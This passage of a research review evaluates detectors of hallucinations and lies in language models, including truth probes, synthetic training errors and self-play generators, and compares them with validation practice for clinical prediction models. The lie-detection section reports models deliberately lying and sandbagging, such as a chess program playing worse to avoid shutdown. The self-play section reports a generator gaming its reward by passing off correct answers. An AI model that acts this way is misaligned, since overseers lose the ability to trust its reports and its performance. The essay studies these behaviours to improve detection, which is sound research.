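The other side of the debate relies mostly on linear probes. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the further a statement's activations lie along it, the more likely the probe is to classify the statement as true. If one direction separates true from false statements on many topics, it is less likely to depend on a quirk of one dataset.

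*The Geometry of Truth* (2023) found that such probes transferred between datasets and did so better in larger models. It also tested whether the probes only detected likely text. Probes trained to predict a text's likelihood did well on data where likely statements were mostly true, but worse than chance where they were mostly false. The truth probes must therefore have used something besides likelihood.

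The failure on negations also seems to depend on the model and the layer. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) questions Levinstein and Herrmann's conclusion and proposes that transfer to negated statements depends more on the language model than on the probe. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France". From layer 4 on, the probes were nearly perfect on new sentences of the same kind. On negated sentences, those from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, so they ranked almost every false sentence above the true ones. Probes from the middle layers handled both kinds well.

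A probe that only detected whether the city and country match would behave just like the early-layer probes. "Paris is not in Australia" is true even though Paris and Australia don't match. In sentences without negation, swapping in a wrong value creates both a falsehood and a mismatch, so only the negated sentences show which one the probe detects.

Layer choice doesn't explain Levinstein and Herrmann's results, because they used layers near the end of the model. But they used an early model, LLaMA 30B, and small neural networks instead of linear probes, and either difference could have affected the results.

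Poulis and colleagues found that truth directions in newer models were reliable mainly for recalled facts. The directions became weaker when checking a statement required several steps, such as counting how many of five cities are in Germany. Telling the model to judge whether the statement was correct also changed the directions and sometimes improved transfer.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) provide the broadest recent evidence in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They trained linear probes on Llama 3.3 70B with five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and descriptions of ethical or unethical behaviour. Probes trained on one kind worked well on the other four. Gemini 3 Pro wrote four of the sets in pairs of true and false statements, so some of the transfer among those four could reflect its way of writing falsehoods. The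 ethical statements came from an older dataset, so transfer to and from them is better evidence of a general signal.

The same probes were close to chance, with an AUROC of about 0.55, on two other tests. In one, the model had changed a correct or incorrect answer to agree with the user. In the other, a prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, and true statements counted as lies because they went against the instruction. A probe that followed only factual truth would have an AUROC near 0 on the second test, so 0.55 means that the prompt had largely disrupted the signal.

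Ying and colleagues then trained one probe on all the datasets together. It did well on every one, and they conclude that a general truth direction exists and that narrower training had failed to find it. But the combined data include the test in which true statements count as lies. To do well on both that test and ordinary facts, the probe must score true statements in opposite ways depending on the prompt. So it doesn't simply detect factual truth, which is what a hallucination detector needs to detect.

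*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes this ambiguity more generally. If the model gives the answer its instructions prescribe in every example used to fit a probe, the fit can't distinguish truth from the prescribed answer. More held-out data of the same kind doesn't help, so the evaluation needs cases where the true answer and the prescribed answer differ. The paper also found that a probe can fail while information about truth is still recoverable from the activations. Poor transfer is therefore evidence against a particular probe, but only weak evidence that the model contains no general truth signal.

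Other recent results are less favourable. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes generally fail on new tasks, because the directions for different tasks have little in common. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reworded statements without changing their meaning and concluded that the signal depends on superficial resemblance to the model's training text. These results and the favourable ones can both be right, because most of the successful transfers are between short statements that a person or program wrote for the purpose, whereas a detector in use has to check whatever the model writes.

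### Twenty-two detectors compared

*PARALLAX* tested its 22 methods on six datasets, running all of them on Llama 3.3 70B and some of them on 12 language models. It also introduced a probe called DRIFT, which averages the activations in each of four upper layers over the answer, then feeds the differences between layers into a logistic regression.

The paper divides the datasets into two groups. In four of them, including HaluEval and TruthfulQA, somebody supplied the right and wrong answers. It describes the other two, RAGTruth and HaluBench, as answers that a model wrote freely. These are some of the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

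| Method | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | HaluBench | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRIFT | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| SAPLMA | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| Activation variance | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Text-similarity control | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |

DRIFT's AUROC fell from 0.96 on HaluEval's supplied answers to 0.62 on answers that Llama wrote to the same questions. The paper attributes most of DRIFT's original score to the way HaluEval was built. That fits the other evidence about HaluEval, but the new answers also brought new errors and new labels, which could account for some of the drop. The size of the drop is also uncertain, because DRIFT's score on the supplied answers is 0.96 in the main table, 0.91 in a table of statistical checks and 0.64 in a table of transfer results. If the score started at 0.64, the drop would be very small.

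The two probes' score of 0.91 on HaluBench is the main evidence in *PARALLAX* that some probes work on freely written answers. But only the RAGTruth answers, about 6% of HaluBench, contain natural errors, and the rest of the errors were injected. *PARALLAX* used 500 HaluBench examples. A random sample of that size would include about 30 from RAGTruth and more than 300 from HaluEval.

The 0.91 may therefore have the same cause as DRIFT's high score on HaluEval. Namjoo and colleagues found that surface features alone are enough to score well on HaluBench's HaluEval examples. The results for other models also suggest this explanation. DRIFT's AUROC on HaluBench was between 0.77 and 0.92 for all 12 models, and the paper notes that model size made no difference. If the probes were using what each model had learned about the world, larger models should have had an advantage, as they did on TruthfulQA.

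RAGTruth's human labels are for answers written by older models. Llama 3.3 would have been reading those answers too, rather than writing its own, so a poor score on RAGTruth doesn't show that a probe would miss Llama's own mistakes.

The text-similarity control, which the paper uses to measure how much of a score could come from wording alone, also has a problem. As printed, its formula computes the similarity between the wrong answer and the right answer to the same question. Both answers in a pair would then get the same score, so the AUROC on a dataset of such pairs would be exactly 0.5, yet the paper reports 0.98 for HaluEval. The researchers may have compared each answer with the reference answer instead. In that case, a right answer identical to the reference would get a perfect score, and the control would do well on almost any dataset of this kind because it uses the reference answers.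 Unlike an evidence-blind baseline, it wouldn't show what a detector could learn without them.

The paper's claim that no method beat chance on RAGTruth also conflicts with its results. The text reports scores between 0.43 and 0.57 for every method, but the table gives 0.39 for one method and 0.78 for activation variance, which measures how much the activations differ between ten sampled answers. Readers can't tell from the paper whether 0.78 is a misprint. If it is, the claim may stand, but if the figure is correct, activation variance worked fairly well on natural errors.

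On TruthfulQA, SAPLMA scores 0.75 (95% interval 0.73 to 0.77), only slightly above the 0.715 that Namjoo and colleagues got from surface features. The two experiments differ in their details, but the small gap makes it unlikely that SAPLMA's score reflects a strong truth signal.

### Lies in a model's own words

If probes and other detectors had trouble only because they were trained on text that the model hadn't written, training them on its own output should fix it. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026), a study on Anthropic's alignment research blog, tested this idea. Its detectors were whole language models fine-tuned to answer whether they had lied, so it didn't directly test probes on activations.

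Lying also differs from hallucinating. The researchers define a lie as a statement that the model makes while knowing it is false. A model that gives a wrong date because it never learned the right one has hallucinated but hasn't lied. Lies should be easier than hallucinations to detect from internal states, because a model that lies also has the correct information.

To collect lies, they first asked a model a question in a neutral setting and recorded its answer. They then asked again under pressure, such as a role to play or a threat, and looked for answers that contradicted the first. In one example, a chess program is told that it will be shut down if its rating rises too high, and it picks a worse move than it chose before. GPT-5 reviewed the cases and changed about 25% of the labels. The full collection has roughly 200,000 examples from 12 settings and eight model families.

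One study fine-tuned Gemma 3 models on half of the types of lie and tested them on the other half. On the types used in training, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On new types, it stayed between 0.70 and 0.75, barely better than asking the model without fine-tuning. Adding more types of lie to the training data didn't help. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, reached 0.98 to 0.99 with a simple prompt and no fine-tuning.

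Whether a detector transferred depended on how similar the settings looked. A detector trained on models denying that they could draw with text characters also caught models playing chess badly on purpose, since both involve a claimed inability. Detectors trained on factual lies didn't catch lies that models told while playing a role.

The models wrote all of these lies themselves, but the researchers designed the situations that produced them. In the chess example, the threat of a shutdown appears only in the version with the lie. In another, a star marks the wrong answer in the version with the lie, and the honest version has no star. A detector could learn to recognise the threat or the star, and it would then do well on that type of lie but fail on others. Hopkins and colleagues likewise suspect that their detectors learned the surface form of each setting. They also suggest that a model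 may have no access to the reasons for its own answers, and that some of the examples labelled as lies weren't lies.

*Did you lie?* tested activation-based detectors on 13 models trained to lie and on models that lied because a prompt told them to. The detectors improved on the prompted lies as the models became more capable, but every detector based on activations or word probabilities did much worse on the trained lies.

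## Can new generators or more realistic synthetic errors solve the problem?

Probes depend on their training examples as much as text classifiers do, so many developers try to improve the examples rather than the detector. Some match the style of correct and incorrect text, some have several models write the errors, and some change how the errors arise. A few of these methods have raised scores on natural errors. For others, the developers tested their detectors only on further injected errors.

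Synthetic data helps when natural errors are too rare to label in sufficient numbers. At the rate that Lin and colleagues found in real peer reviews, collecting 1,000 errors would require checking about 58,000 reviews. Using their injection procedure, the same researchers found 10.1 million ways to pair a review sentence with a type of error, including types that hardly ever occur in practice.

Because developers know where they put each error, they can also train a detector to mark the wrong words instead of flagging the whole text. Qiu and colleagues add that developers can generate fresh test examples, which helps when older ones may have leaked into a model's training data. In He and colleagues' bug-finding experiments, training on real bugs improved detectors most when they had first been trained on injected bugs.

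Relying on synthetic data for testing is riskier. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) demonstrates this with a classifier trained on correctly labeled synthetic images and deliberately mislabeled real ones. The classifier could fit both sets of labels only because the two kinds of image were distinguishable. It did well on synthetic images and badly on real ones, and no test on synthetic images would have exposed the failure. The experiment is a worst case, since nobody would train a detector this way on purpose.

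### Matching styles and mixing generators

Xie and colleagues tried to remove style differences between correct and incorrect replies in three dialogue datasets. They had Claude 3 Sonnet describe the style of the correct replies in batches, then merge the descriptions into a short list of traits, such as a friendly tone and brief answers. They included this list in the prompt for writing errors, along with one of three error types: a wrong name, an irrelevant reply or a nonsensical one. In their example of a wrong name, the singer Chris Brown becomes the basketball player LeBron James. All the test errors were injected, so the results are not direct evidence about natural errors.

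Matching the style made little difference. Averaged over the three datasets, detectors had an F1 of 0.956 when neither the training nor the test errors used the style list, and 0.938 when both did. On errors from models that weren't used to generate the training errors, detectors trained with the list did slightly worse than those trained without it (0.846 against 0.867).

The paper's results for moving to a new dialogue dataset contradict each other. In the main table, the version with the style list scores higher, at 0.867 against 0.824 for the version without it. But the detailed scores for the version without the list average 0.889, which would reverse the order.

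Mixing generators helped more. Training sets that combined errors from two or three models, without being any larger, raised the average F1 on other models' errors from 0.846 to 0.878. That is still only slightly better than the 0.86 a detector would get by flagging everything. The choice of model mattered more than the number of models, as the averages for single generators show:

| Model that wrote the training errors | F1 on its own errors | F1 on the other five models' errors |
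|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0.985 | 0.708 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.958 | 0.844 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.940 | 0.854 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.938 | 0.844 |
| Mixtral Large | 0.924 | 0.904 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.884 | 0.921 |

A developer who tested each detector only on its own generator's errors would have chosen the one trained on Llama 2 13B, which was the worst of the six on the other generators' errors. The set of "other" generators differed slightly for each detector, but if all six detectors had been equally good, this would have produced a gap of only about two points between the first and last rows, not the actual 21. Llama 2 13B's errors probably contained giveaways that its detector learned to rely on.

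Xie and colleagues also removed one error type at a time from the training data. The detectors still detected irrelevant and nonsensical replies almost as well as before. Average F1 for wrong names, the only one of the three error types that resembles an ordinary factual mistake, fell from 0.880 to 0.640. With mixed generators, F1 for wrong names fell only from 0.842 to 0.786, so the variety partly made up for the missing error type.

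### Rewriting both the right and the wrong answers

Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 write both the hallucinated and the faithful versions of each chatbot reply, so their detector couldn't succeed just by recognising GPT-4's writing. They tested the method on natural errors, using replies that GPT-4 gave when it acted as a chatbot and answered users from a set of supplied facts. Crowd workers judged whether the facts supported each reply.

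They fine-tuned T5-base, a small language model, on the rewrites and on two older kinds of synthetic data. These are the F1 scores, averaged over the two classes, on 312 labelled replies:

| Detector | F1 |
|---|---|
| T5-base, trained on rewrites of both kinds | 0.762 |
| T5-base, trained on HaluEval | 0.702 |
| SCALE, an entailment method with no training on this task | 0.687 |
| T5-base, trained on FADE (mostly swapped names) | 0.625 |
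| G-Eval, which prompts GPT-4 as a judge | 0.608 |

The lead over HaluEval is small for a test set of 312 replies and could partly be chance. The test set also contains only replies with high-confidence labels, so it leaves out borderline cases. On BEGIN, a second dataset of natural errors with three classes of reply, the lead over the best competing synthetic data was even smaller (0.473 against 0.459).

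The rewrites resembled the chatbot's natural errors more closely than the older data did. Unsupported attributes made up 54% of the natural errors and 53% of the rewrites. New names accounted for 5% of the natural errors, 16% of the rewrites, 37% of HaluEval's errors and 68% of FADE's. But 31% of the natural errors fitted none of the researchers' categories, compared with 5% of the rewrites, so the rewrites still covered some kinds of natural error poorly.

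To find out whether the faithful rewrites mattered, Zhang and colleagues replaced them with the chatbot's original replies. F1 fell from 0.762 to 0.683. We would expect this drop if the detector had started to recognise GPT-4's rewriting, which now appeared only in the hallucinated class. Worse labels could also explain it, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. In a sample of 100, people judged only 41% of the original replies faithful, compared with 51% of the faithful rewrites, so the replacement put more hallucinations into the "correct" class.

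### Changing the document instead of the claim

*MiniCheck* (2024) introduced a different way to create an unsupported statement, which is to remove its support and leave the statement unchanged. The first method starts with a human-written claim, which GPT-3.5 splits into separate facts. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only when combined. GPT-4 then turns all the sentences into a document that supports the claim. To create a document that doesn't support the claim, the method leaves out one of the sentences and has GPT-4 write the document again. A second method starts with human-written documents and removes their sentences one at a time.

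The same claim therefore appears with both labels, and GPT-4 writes both the supporting and the non-supporting document. A detector can't learn that a certain phrase in a claim means "false", because the phrase occurs just as often when the claim is supported.

Some shortcuts may remain. The researchers also made shorter claims from subsets of the facts. Take a claim with two facts, and three documents: one complete, one missing support for the first fact, and one missing support for the second. Each single fact is unsupported in one of the three documents, but the combined claim is unsupported in two. A program that ignored the documents and flagged every combined claim would catch two of the four unsupported pairs and pass four of the five supported ones, a balanced accuracy of 0.65. (The researchers filtered and sampled their pairs, so the real figure could be lower or higher.)

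The researchers tested on natural errors by combining ten human-labelled datasets into a benchmark called LLM-AggreFact and leaving out any dataset with injected errors. Most of the claims come from language models, and one dataset contains claims written by people. The researchers used a fixed threshold instead of tuning one for each dataset.

The best MiniCheck detector, with 770 million parameters, had an average balanced accuracy of 74.7%, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4, and cost less than 1/400 as much. The same base model trained only on ANLI, a standard entailment dataset, scored 61.4%. MiniCheck's training data also included part of ANLI, but using more of it didn't help, so most of the 13-point difference probably comes from the synthetic examples.

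A second comparison better isolates the effect of the synthetic data. The researchers further trained AlignScore, an existing detector, on only their 14,000 synthetic examples. Its average score rose from 70.4% to 72.7%. The biggest gain was on CNN/Daily Mail summaries, from 52.4% to 63.7%, while four of the ten datasets showed small losses. Some of the gain may come from scores that suited the fixed threshold better, although the researchers report similar results with tuned thresholds. Lynx, by contrast, lost accuracy on natural errors after training mostly on injected ones. The two detectors differ in too many ways to attribute their different results solely to how the training errors were made, but MiniCheck is good evidence that synthetic training data can improve detection of natural errors.

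### A generator that adapts to the detector

A fixed generator keeps making the same kinds of error, and the detector may end up learning its habits. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Self-Play*, train the generator as well, in a loop:

1. They fine-tune a detector on human-labelled answers from RAGTruth.
2. A copy of the same base model reads a question and some passages and writes a wrong answer. The prompt doesn't prescribe an error type.
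3. The detector judges the answer ten times. If it catches the error in a share *r* of those attempts, the generator's reward is 1 − *r*, except that an error the detector never catches earns nothing. An error caught three times out of ten earns 0.7.
4. Reinforcement learning makes high-reward answers more likely. The researchers then freeze the generator and train the detector on its errors, along with answers that the base model wrote while keeping to the passages.

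The easiest way for the generator to get past the detector is to write a correct answer, which would then enter the training data labelled "hallucinated". In a version without safeguards, none of the ten inspected outputs contained an error. The researchers therefore rewarded an output only if it omitted the known right answer or contained a name found in neither the question nor the passages, and they penalised evasive replies. Nine of ten inspected outputs then contained real errors, though with such a small sample the true share could be as low as about 55%.

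The test errors were natural, but the initial training data and the main test both came from RAGTruth. One round of the loop raised average F1 from 78.9% to 80.5% for a detector built on Qwen2.5 7B, and from 77.3% to 78.4% for one built on Llama 3.1 8B.

A version that writes out its reasoning gained more, from 67.4% to 74.3% in three rounds, close to GPT-4o's 74.5%. Further training on RAGTruth's human labels without the loop reached only 70.1%. Much of the improvement came from data-to-text writing, where F1 rose from 68.5% to 81.4%, but flagging every data-to-text answer as hallucinated gives an F1 of about 78%.

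Yang and colleagues also tested a detector built on Qwen3 4B on a cleaned version of LLM-AggreFact, which now has 11 datasets. The detector's average F1 rose from 82.5% to 84.4% in two rounds. One dataset comes from RAGTruth, and without it the gain is slightly larger, from 81.4% to 84.0%. The gain on the other ten is better evidence of transfer because they played no part in training.

They then repeated the experiment with a generator that never changed. After the first round, the detector scored 83.3% on natural errors, nearly as well as with the adapting generator. After a second round of data from the same fixed generator, it fell to 73.6%, nine points below its starting score. This drop would be expected if the detector was increasingly learning patterns specific to that generator. But long training on examples that have become too easy might also hurt its performance for other reasons,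 and the paper gives no margin of error for these scores.

### What does a change of generator prove?

Developers often test for shortcuts by having a different model write the test errors. If the score drops, as it did for most of the detectors in Xie and colleagues' experiment, the detector has learned something specific to the original model. A stable score is harder to interpret, because the model is only one part of the generation procedure.

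Lin and colleagues carried out a careful version of this test for HalluPeer, their dataset of errors in peer reviews. They collected human-written reviews of machine-learning papers and built a tree of error types with 205 end points. "Number", for instance, branches into "year discrepancy", which branches into "citation year substitution". Qwen3-32B rewrote single sentences to introduce a specified type of error. It then checked whether the new sentence still meant the same as the old one, and the researchers discarded those that did. (This check establishes that the meaning changed, which isn't quite the same as establishing that the new sentence is false.)

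They fine-tuned a detector, also built on Qwen3-32B, on these errors. For the new test sets, Mistral Small 3.1 and Llama 3.3 70B wrote and checked the errors instead. These are the F1 scores for deciding whether a whole review contains an error:

| Reviews from | Errors by Qwen | Errors by Mistral | Errors by Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2024 | 89.8% | 87.8% | 91.7% |
| ICLR 2024 | 89.1% | 87.9% | 89.2% |

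The scores changed by at most two points, and they rose with Llama's errors. For single sentences, they changed by at most 1.4 points. Lin and colleagues conclude that the detector recognises inconsistencies in meaning rather than merely exploiting quirks of wording.

The results make it unlikely that the detector depended on Qwen's quirks. But the error types, instructions, source reviews and correct examples stayed the same. Mistral and Llama had also influenced the choice of error types, because the researchers kept a type from Qwen's tree only if one of the other two models had generated something similar.

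A shortcut that all three models share would also keep working after the change. In HalluPeer, people wrote every correct sentence and a language model rewrote every incorrect one. A detector could therefore do well by recognising machine-edited sentences, whichever model edited them. The training data contain no machine-edited sentences that remained true, so the detector would have had no examples from which to learn to ignore the editing.

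HaluEval's length problem shows how a shortcut can persist when the generator changes. If another model received the same prompt and also answered in sentences, its wrong answers would again be much longer than the right ones. A detector that measured only length would then pass a cross-generator test with almost the same score.

### HalluPeer on real reviews

Lin and colleagues also tested their detectors on the 1,161 real NeurIPS reviews, with no injected errors. Experts labelled these reviews without seeing any detector's output. People wrote the reviews, so the 20 errors in them are human mistakes. In a separate sample of real reviews, the mistakes included naming the model Phi-3 when the paper had used Phi-2, and calling a lower bound an upper bound.

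Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen2.5-7B appear twice in the results, before and after fine-tuning on injected errors in ICLR reviews:

| Detector | Errors caught (of 20) | False alarms (of 1,141) | Positive predictive value | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned | 20 | 252 | 7.4% | 0.89 |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted only | 19 | 337 | 5.3% | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 16 | 264 | 5.7% | 0.78 |
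| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted only | 14 | 388 | 3.5% | 0.68 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prompted only | 20 | 376 | 5.1% | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, prompted only | 17 | 3 | 85% | 0.92 |

The best fine-tuned detector caught all 20 errors, but it could still miss as many as one error in six. The 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from about 83% to 100%, because a detector with sensitivity *s* has an *s*²⁰ chance of catching all 20, which is 2.5% when *s* is about 0.83.

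Most of its flags were false alarms, but as a first filter it would still spare an editor from checking 77% of the reviews.

The detector responds to something connected with real mistakes. It couldn't have produced this result by recognising only machine editing, because no language model had edited these reviews to add errors. But Qwen3-32B already caught 19 of the 20 before training on any injected errors, so the high sensitivity after training isn't evidence that training taught it to find real mistakes. Training had a clearer effect on false alarms, removing 85 of them, which is too large a difference to attribute to chance.

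Training also helped less on real errors than on injected ones. On injected errors in NeurIPS reviews, the same fine-tuning raised accuracy from 63% to 86%, in a test where about half the reviews contained an error. On the real reviews, it raised balanced accuracy from 83% to 89%. The real reviews left less room for improvement, but fine-tuning also eliminated a smaller share of the original mistakes (about 36%, compared with 62%).

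The fine-tuned detector also raised false alarms more often on real reviews, with a false-positive rate of 22.1%, compared with the roughly 13% implied by its published scores on the injected test. One likely reason is that the researchers filtered HalluPeer's correct examples, using a language model to compare each review with the meta-review (the summary assessment of the paper) and keeping only reviews that clearly agreed with it. Real reviews are more varied, and some repeat exaggerated claims from the paper itself, which the detector tended to attribute to the reviewer.

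The experts may have missed errors too. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-32B caught 95% of the real errors but only 61% of the injected ones, possibly because the experts had found mainly the conspicuous mistakes. In that case, the detector's true sensitivity would be lower, and some of its 252 apparent false alarms would be real errors. A separate check suggests that few were. Lin and colleagues ran a fine-tuned detector on 13,803 reviews and had experts examine 200 of the flagged passages. Only 11 (5.5%) contained a real error, close to the 7.4% from the labelled reviews.

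Claude Opus 4.7, which was not trained on HalluPeer, caught 17 of the 20 errors with only three false alarms. With so few errors, the difference between 17 and 20 could easily be chance, but the difference between 3 and 252 false alarms is too large to be. Lin and colleagues suggest using the fine-tuned detector to select candidates and leaving the final decision to a person or a stronger model.

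## What do clinical researchers require before trusting a prediction model in a new setting?

The HalluPeer detector raised false alarms more often on real reviews than on its own test set. Medical statisticians have studied similar drops in performance for decades, because doctors often rely on models developed with patients from other hospitals.

A clinical prediction model uses facts about a person to calculate a health outcome, usually the probability that the person has a disease or will develop one. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024) give the example of a logistic regression model for the risk of dying within 30 days of a heart attack. The model multiplies eight predictors by fixed weights, adds the results to get a score *s*, and converts the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). The researchers developed it on 2,188 patients,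 135 of whom died, and applied it unchanged to 38,642 others.

On the new patients, the model had an AUROC of 0.81 (often called the c-statistic in clinical papers), and the number of deaths was within about 1% of the number it predicted. But it overestimated the risk for patients whose predicted risk was above 20%. A doctor deciding how to treat those patients would have had misleading figures, despite the good AUROC.

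Researchers distrust a model's score on its own development data because every model fits some patterns that arose by chance (overfitting). Internal validation, such as testing on a randomly held-back part of the data, can reveal overfitting but not how the model performs on a different population. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of 104 cardiovascular disease models whose median AUROC fell from 0.76 in the development data to 0.64 in new data. About a third of the fall occurred because the new patients were more alike, which made them harder to rank by risk.

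### Reproducibility and transportability

In 1999, Justice and colleagues distinguished reproducibility, the ability to predict accurately for new patients from the same population, from transportability, the ability to do so for patients from "a different but plausibly related population". *Assessment of reproducibility of cancer survival risk predictions across medical centers* (Chen and Chen, 2013) quotes their definitions.

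A random split of a hallucination dataset tests only reproducibility, because both parts come from the same generation procedure.

Justice and colleagues also listed ways a new population can differ. The patients may come from another period or place, their disease may be more or less advanced, and researchers may have collected the data by other methods or followed the patients for a different length of time. Later papers often use the terms temporal validation (later patients), geographic validation (other hospitals or countries) and domain validation (another kind of patient or care, such as hospital patients for a model developed in general practice). A model that succeeds in one of these may fail in another, for instance by working on next year's patients but not on patients abroad.

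In an external validation, researchers test the model as it stands, so they can't refit it to the new data, as Riley and colleagues point out. ReDeEP's higher score on the Dolly dataset, for example, isn't an external validation result, because researchers had used Dolly to choose its settings.

A new dataset isn't always a new population. If the new patients closely resemble the old ones, the study tests reproducibility again, so Riley and colleagues repeat Debray and colleagues' recommendation to measure how closely the two datasets are related. For example, two-thirds of HaluBench's examples come from HaluEval, so it would be a weak external test for a detector trained on HaluEval.

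### Why no model is simply "validated"

Van Calster and colleagues argue that researchers should never call a model "validated" or "externally valid", for three reasons.

Patient populations differ from place to place, so a hospital can't tell from a model's average performance alone how well it will work there. One model for the risk of dying from COVID-19 in hospital had an average AUROC of 0.77 across 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. The 95% prediction interval, the range to expect in a new group, ran from 0.63 (barely useful) to 0.87 (good).

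Measurements also differ. In a study of 2,407 women with ovarian tumours, the share of patients recorded as using hormonal therapy ranged from about 0 to 20% across clinicians, partly because they disagreed about what counted as using it. A model can perform worse even when the new measurements are more careful, because its weights were fitted to the cruder measurements in its development data.

Populations and measurements also change over time. EuroSCORE predicts deaths after heart surgery. In data on 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, the death rate fell from 4.1% to 2.8% while the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. By the end, the model predicted 2.7 times as many deaths as occurred. Its AUROC did not steadily decline, so anyone who monitored only the AUROC would have missed the overprediction.

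Van Calster and colleagues still see value in validation. They would find good recent results from tens of varied locations reassuring, though these wouldn't guarantee that the model works at the next one. They reject fixed pass marks, such as an AUROC above 0.7 or 0.8, as unscientific. They also question journals that require an external validation in every paper on a new model, since researchers may then report only a setting where the model did well. They advise hospitals to test a model locally before using it and to keep monitoring it afterwards.

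### Stating what a score estimates

Alpers and Westphal (2026), in *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling*, agree that nobody can validate a model for every setting. They want each study to specify its estimand, the exact quantity it aims to estimate. Their framework has six parts: the prediction task, the model, the performance measures, the patient population, the clinical context, and technical requirements such as how complete the data must be. The last three can differ between development and use, so researchers also state how the two settings are related, for example that the test patients come from a country absent from the training data.

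Researchers then describe two estimands. The theoretical estimand is the performance they want to know about, in the setting where people will use the model. The empirical estimand is the performance they can measure with the data they have. The differences between them make up the validation gap.

Suppose a bank wants to know what share of its chatbot's errors Lynx would catch next year. Lynx's published score on FinanceBench is its accuracy on a set of answers, half of which contain an error that GPT-4o injected. That score differs from what the bank wants to know in the performance measure, where the errors came from, which model wrote the answers, the share of wrong answers, and the date. Alpers and Westphal have no method yet for calculating how much such differences matter, so listing them doesn't tell the bank how far to discount the score.

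A new setting doesn't always lower performance. Alpers and Westphal trained models to predict death within 14 days of a stroke, using data from five countries. The AUROC averaged only 0.012 lower in a country left out of training than in a random split (95% interval from 0.051 lower to 0.028 higher). But performance in a new country was much less certain. For a model trained on 5,000 patients, the 95% interval for AUROC was 0.67 to 0.88 in a new country, compared with 0.73 to 0.83 on patients from the same countries. All the patients came from one clinical trial with the same entry rules, so ordinary hospital data might vary more.

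Few clinical researchers follow this advice. Alpers and Westphal searched abstracts on clinical prediction models and found that about 14% of those from 2025 described an external validation. They also read 90 papers from 2021 that appeared to include one, but only 56% of these actually included one and specified what kind of transfer it tested.

### X-ray models that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. Their 158,323 images came from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The labels marked pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

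A network trained on images from both Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUROC of 0.931 on held-out images from those two sources, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without using the images, gave an AUROC of 0.861 on the same held-out set.

When images from Mount Sinai and NIH are pooled, about 73% of the pairs that AUROC compares match a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia against an NIH patient without it, based on the published rates. A model can rank those pairs correctly just by recognising the hospital. A separate network identified the source of more than 99.9% of the images from the two hospitals. One clue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right, but most other parts of the image also revealed the source. RAGTruth's pooled tasks cause the same problem, because a detector can rank pairs correctly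 by recognising the task.

The network's ability to detect pneumonia may not have dropped at all in Indiana. Within a single source, its AUROC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH, so its 0.815 in Indiana was slightly better than either. The high pooled score had mainly exaggerated what it could do from the start. (Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so its 95% interval is wide, from 0.745 to 0.885.)

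To test whether differences in prevalence cause a network to rely on the hospital, Zech and colleagues built new datasets with 10,000 patients from each of the two sources. Pneumonia always affected 5% of patients overall, but its distribution varied:

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUROC, same two sources | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
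| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly a patient's hospital predicted pneumonia, the higher the networks scored on the internal test and the lower they scored on the external test. A developer who had only the internal test would therefore have chosen the network with the lowest external score of the three.

Restricting the data to one hospital doesn't necessarily help. At Mount Sinai, the emergency department and the wards used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and a network could tell images from the two departments apart every time. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards than in the emergency department (41.1% against 32.8%).

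Van Calster and colleagues describe a similar result for hip fractures. A model had an AUROC of 0.78 on a random split of X-rays from several sites. When researchers matched patients with and without fractures on age, sex, weight, pain and recent falls, the AUROC dropped to 0.67. When they also matched them on the scanner and hospital variables such as the urgency of the order, it dropped to 0.52. Urgency may reflect a doctor's justified suspicion, so not all of the lost performance came from meaningless clues. But the model added almost nothing to what the hospital already had on record.

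### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, which supplies software to 56% of US hospitals and health systems, developed a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis, and found an AUROC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, although it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Only about 12% of the patients with an alert had sepsis.

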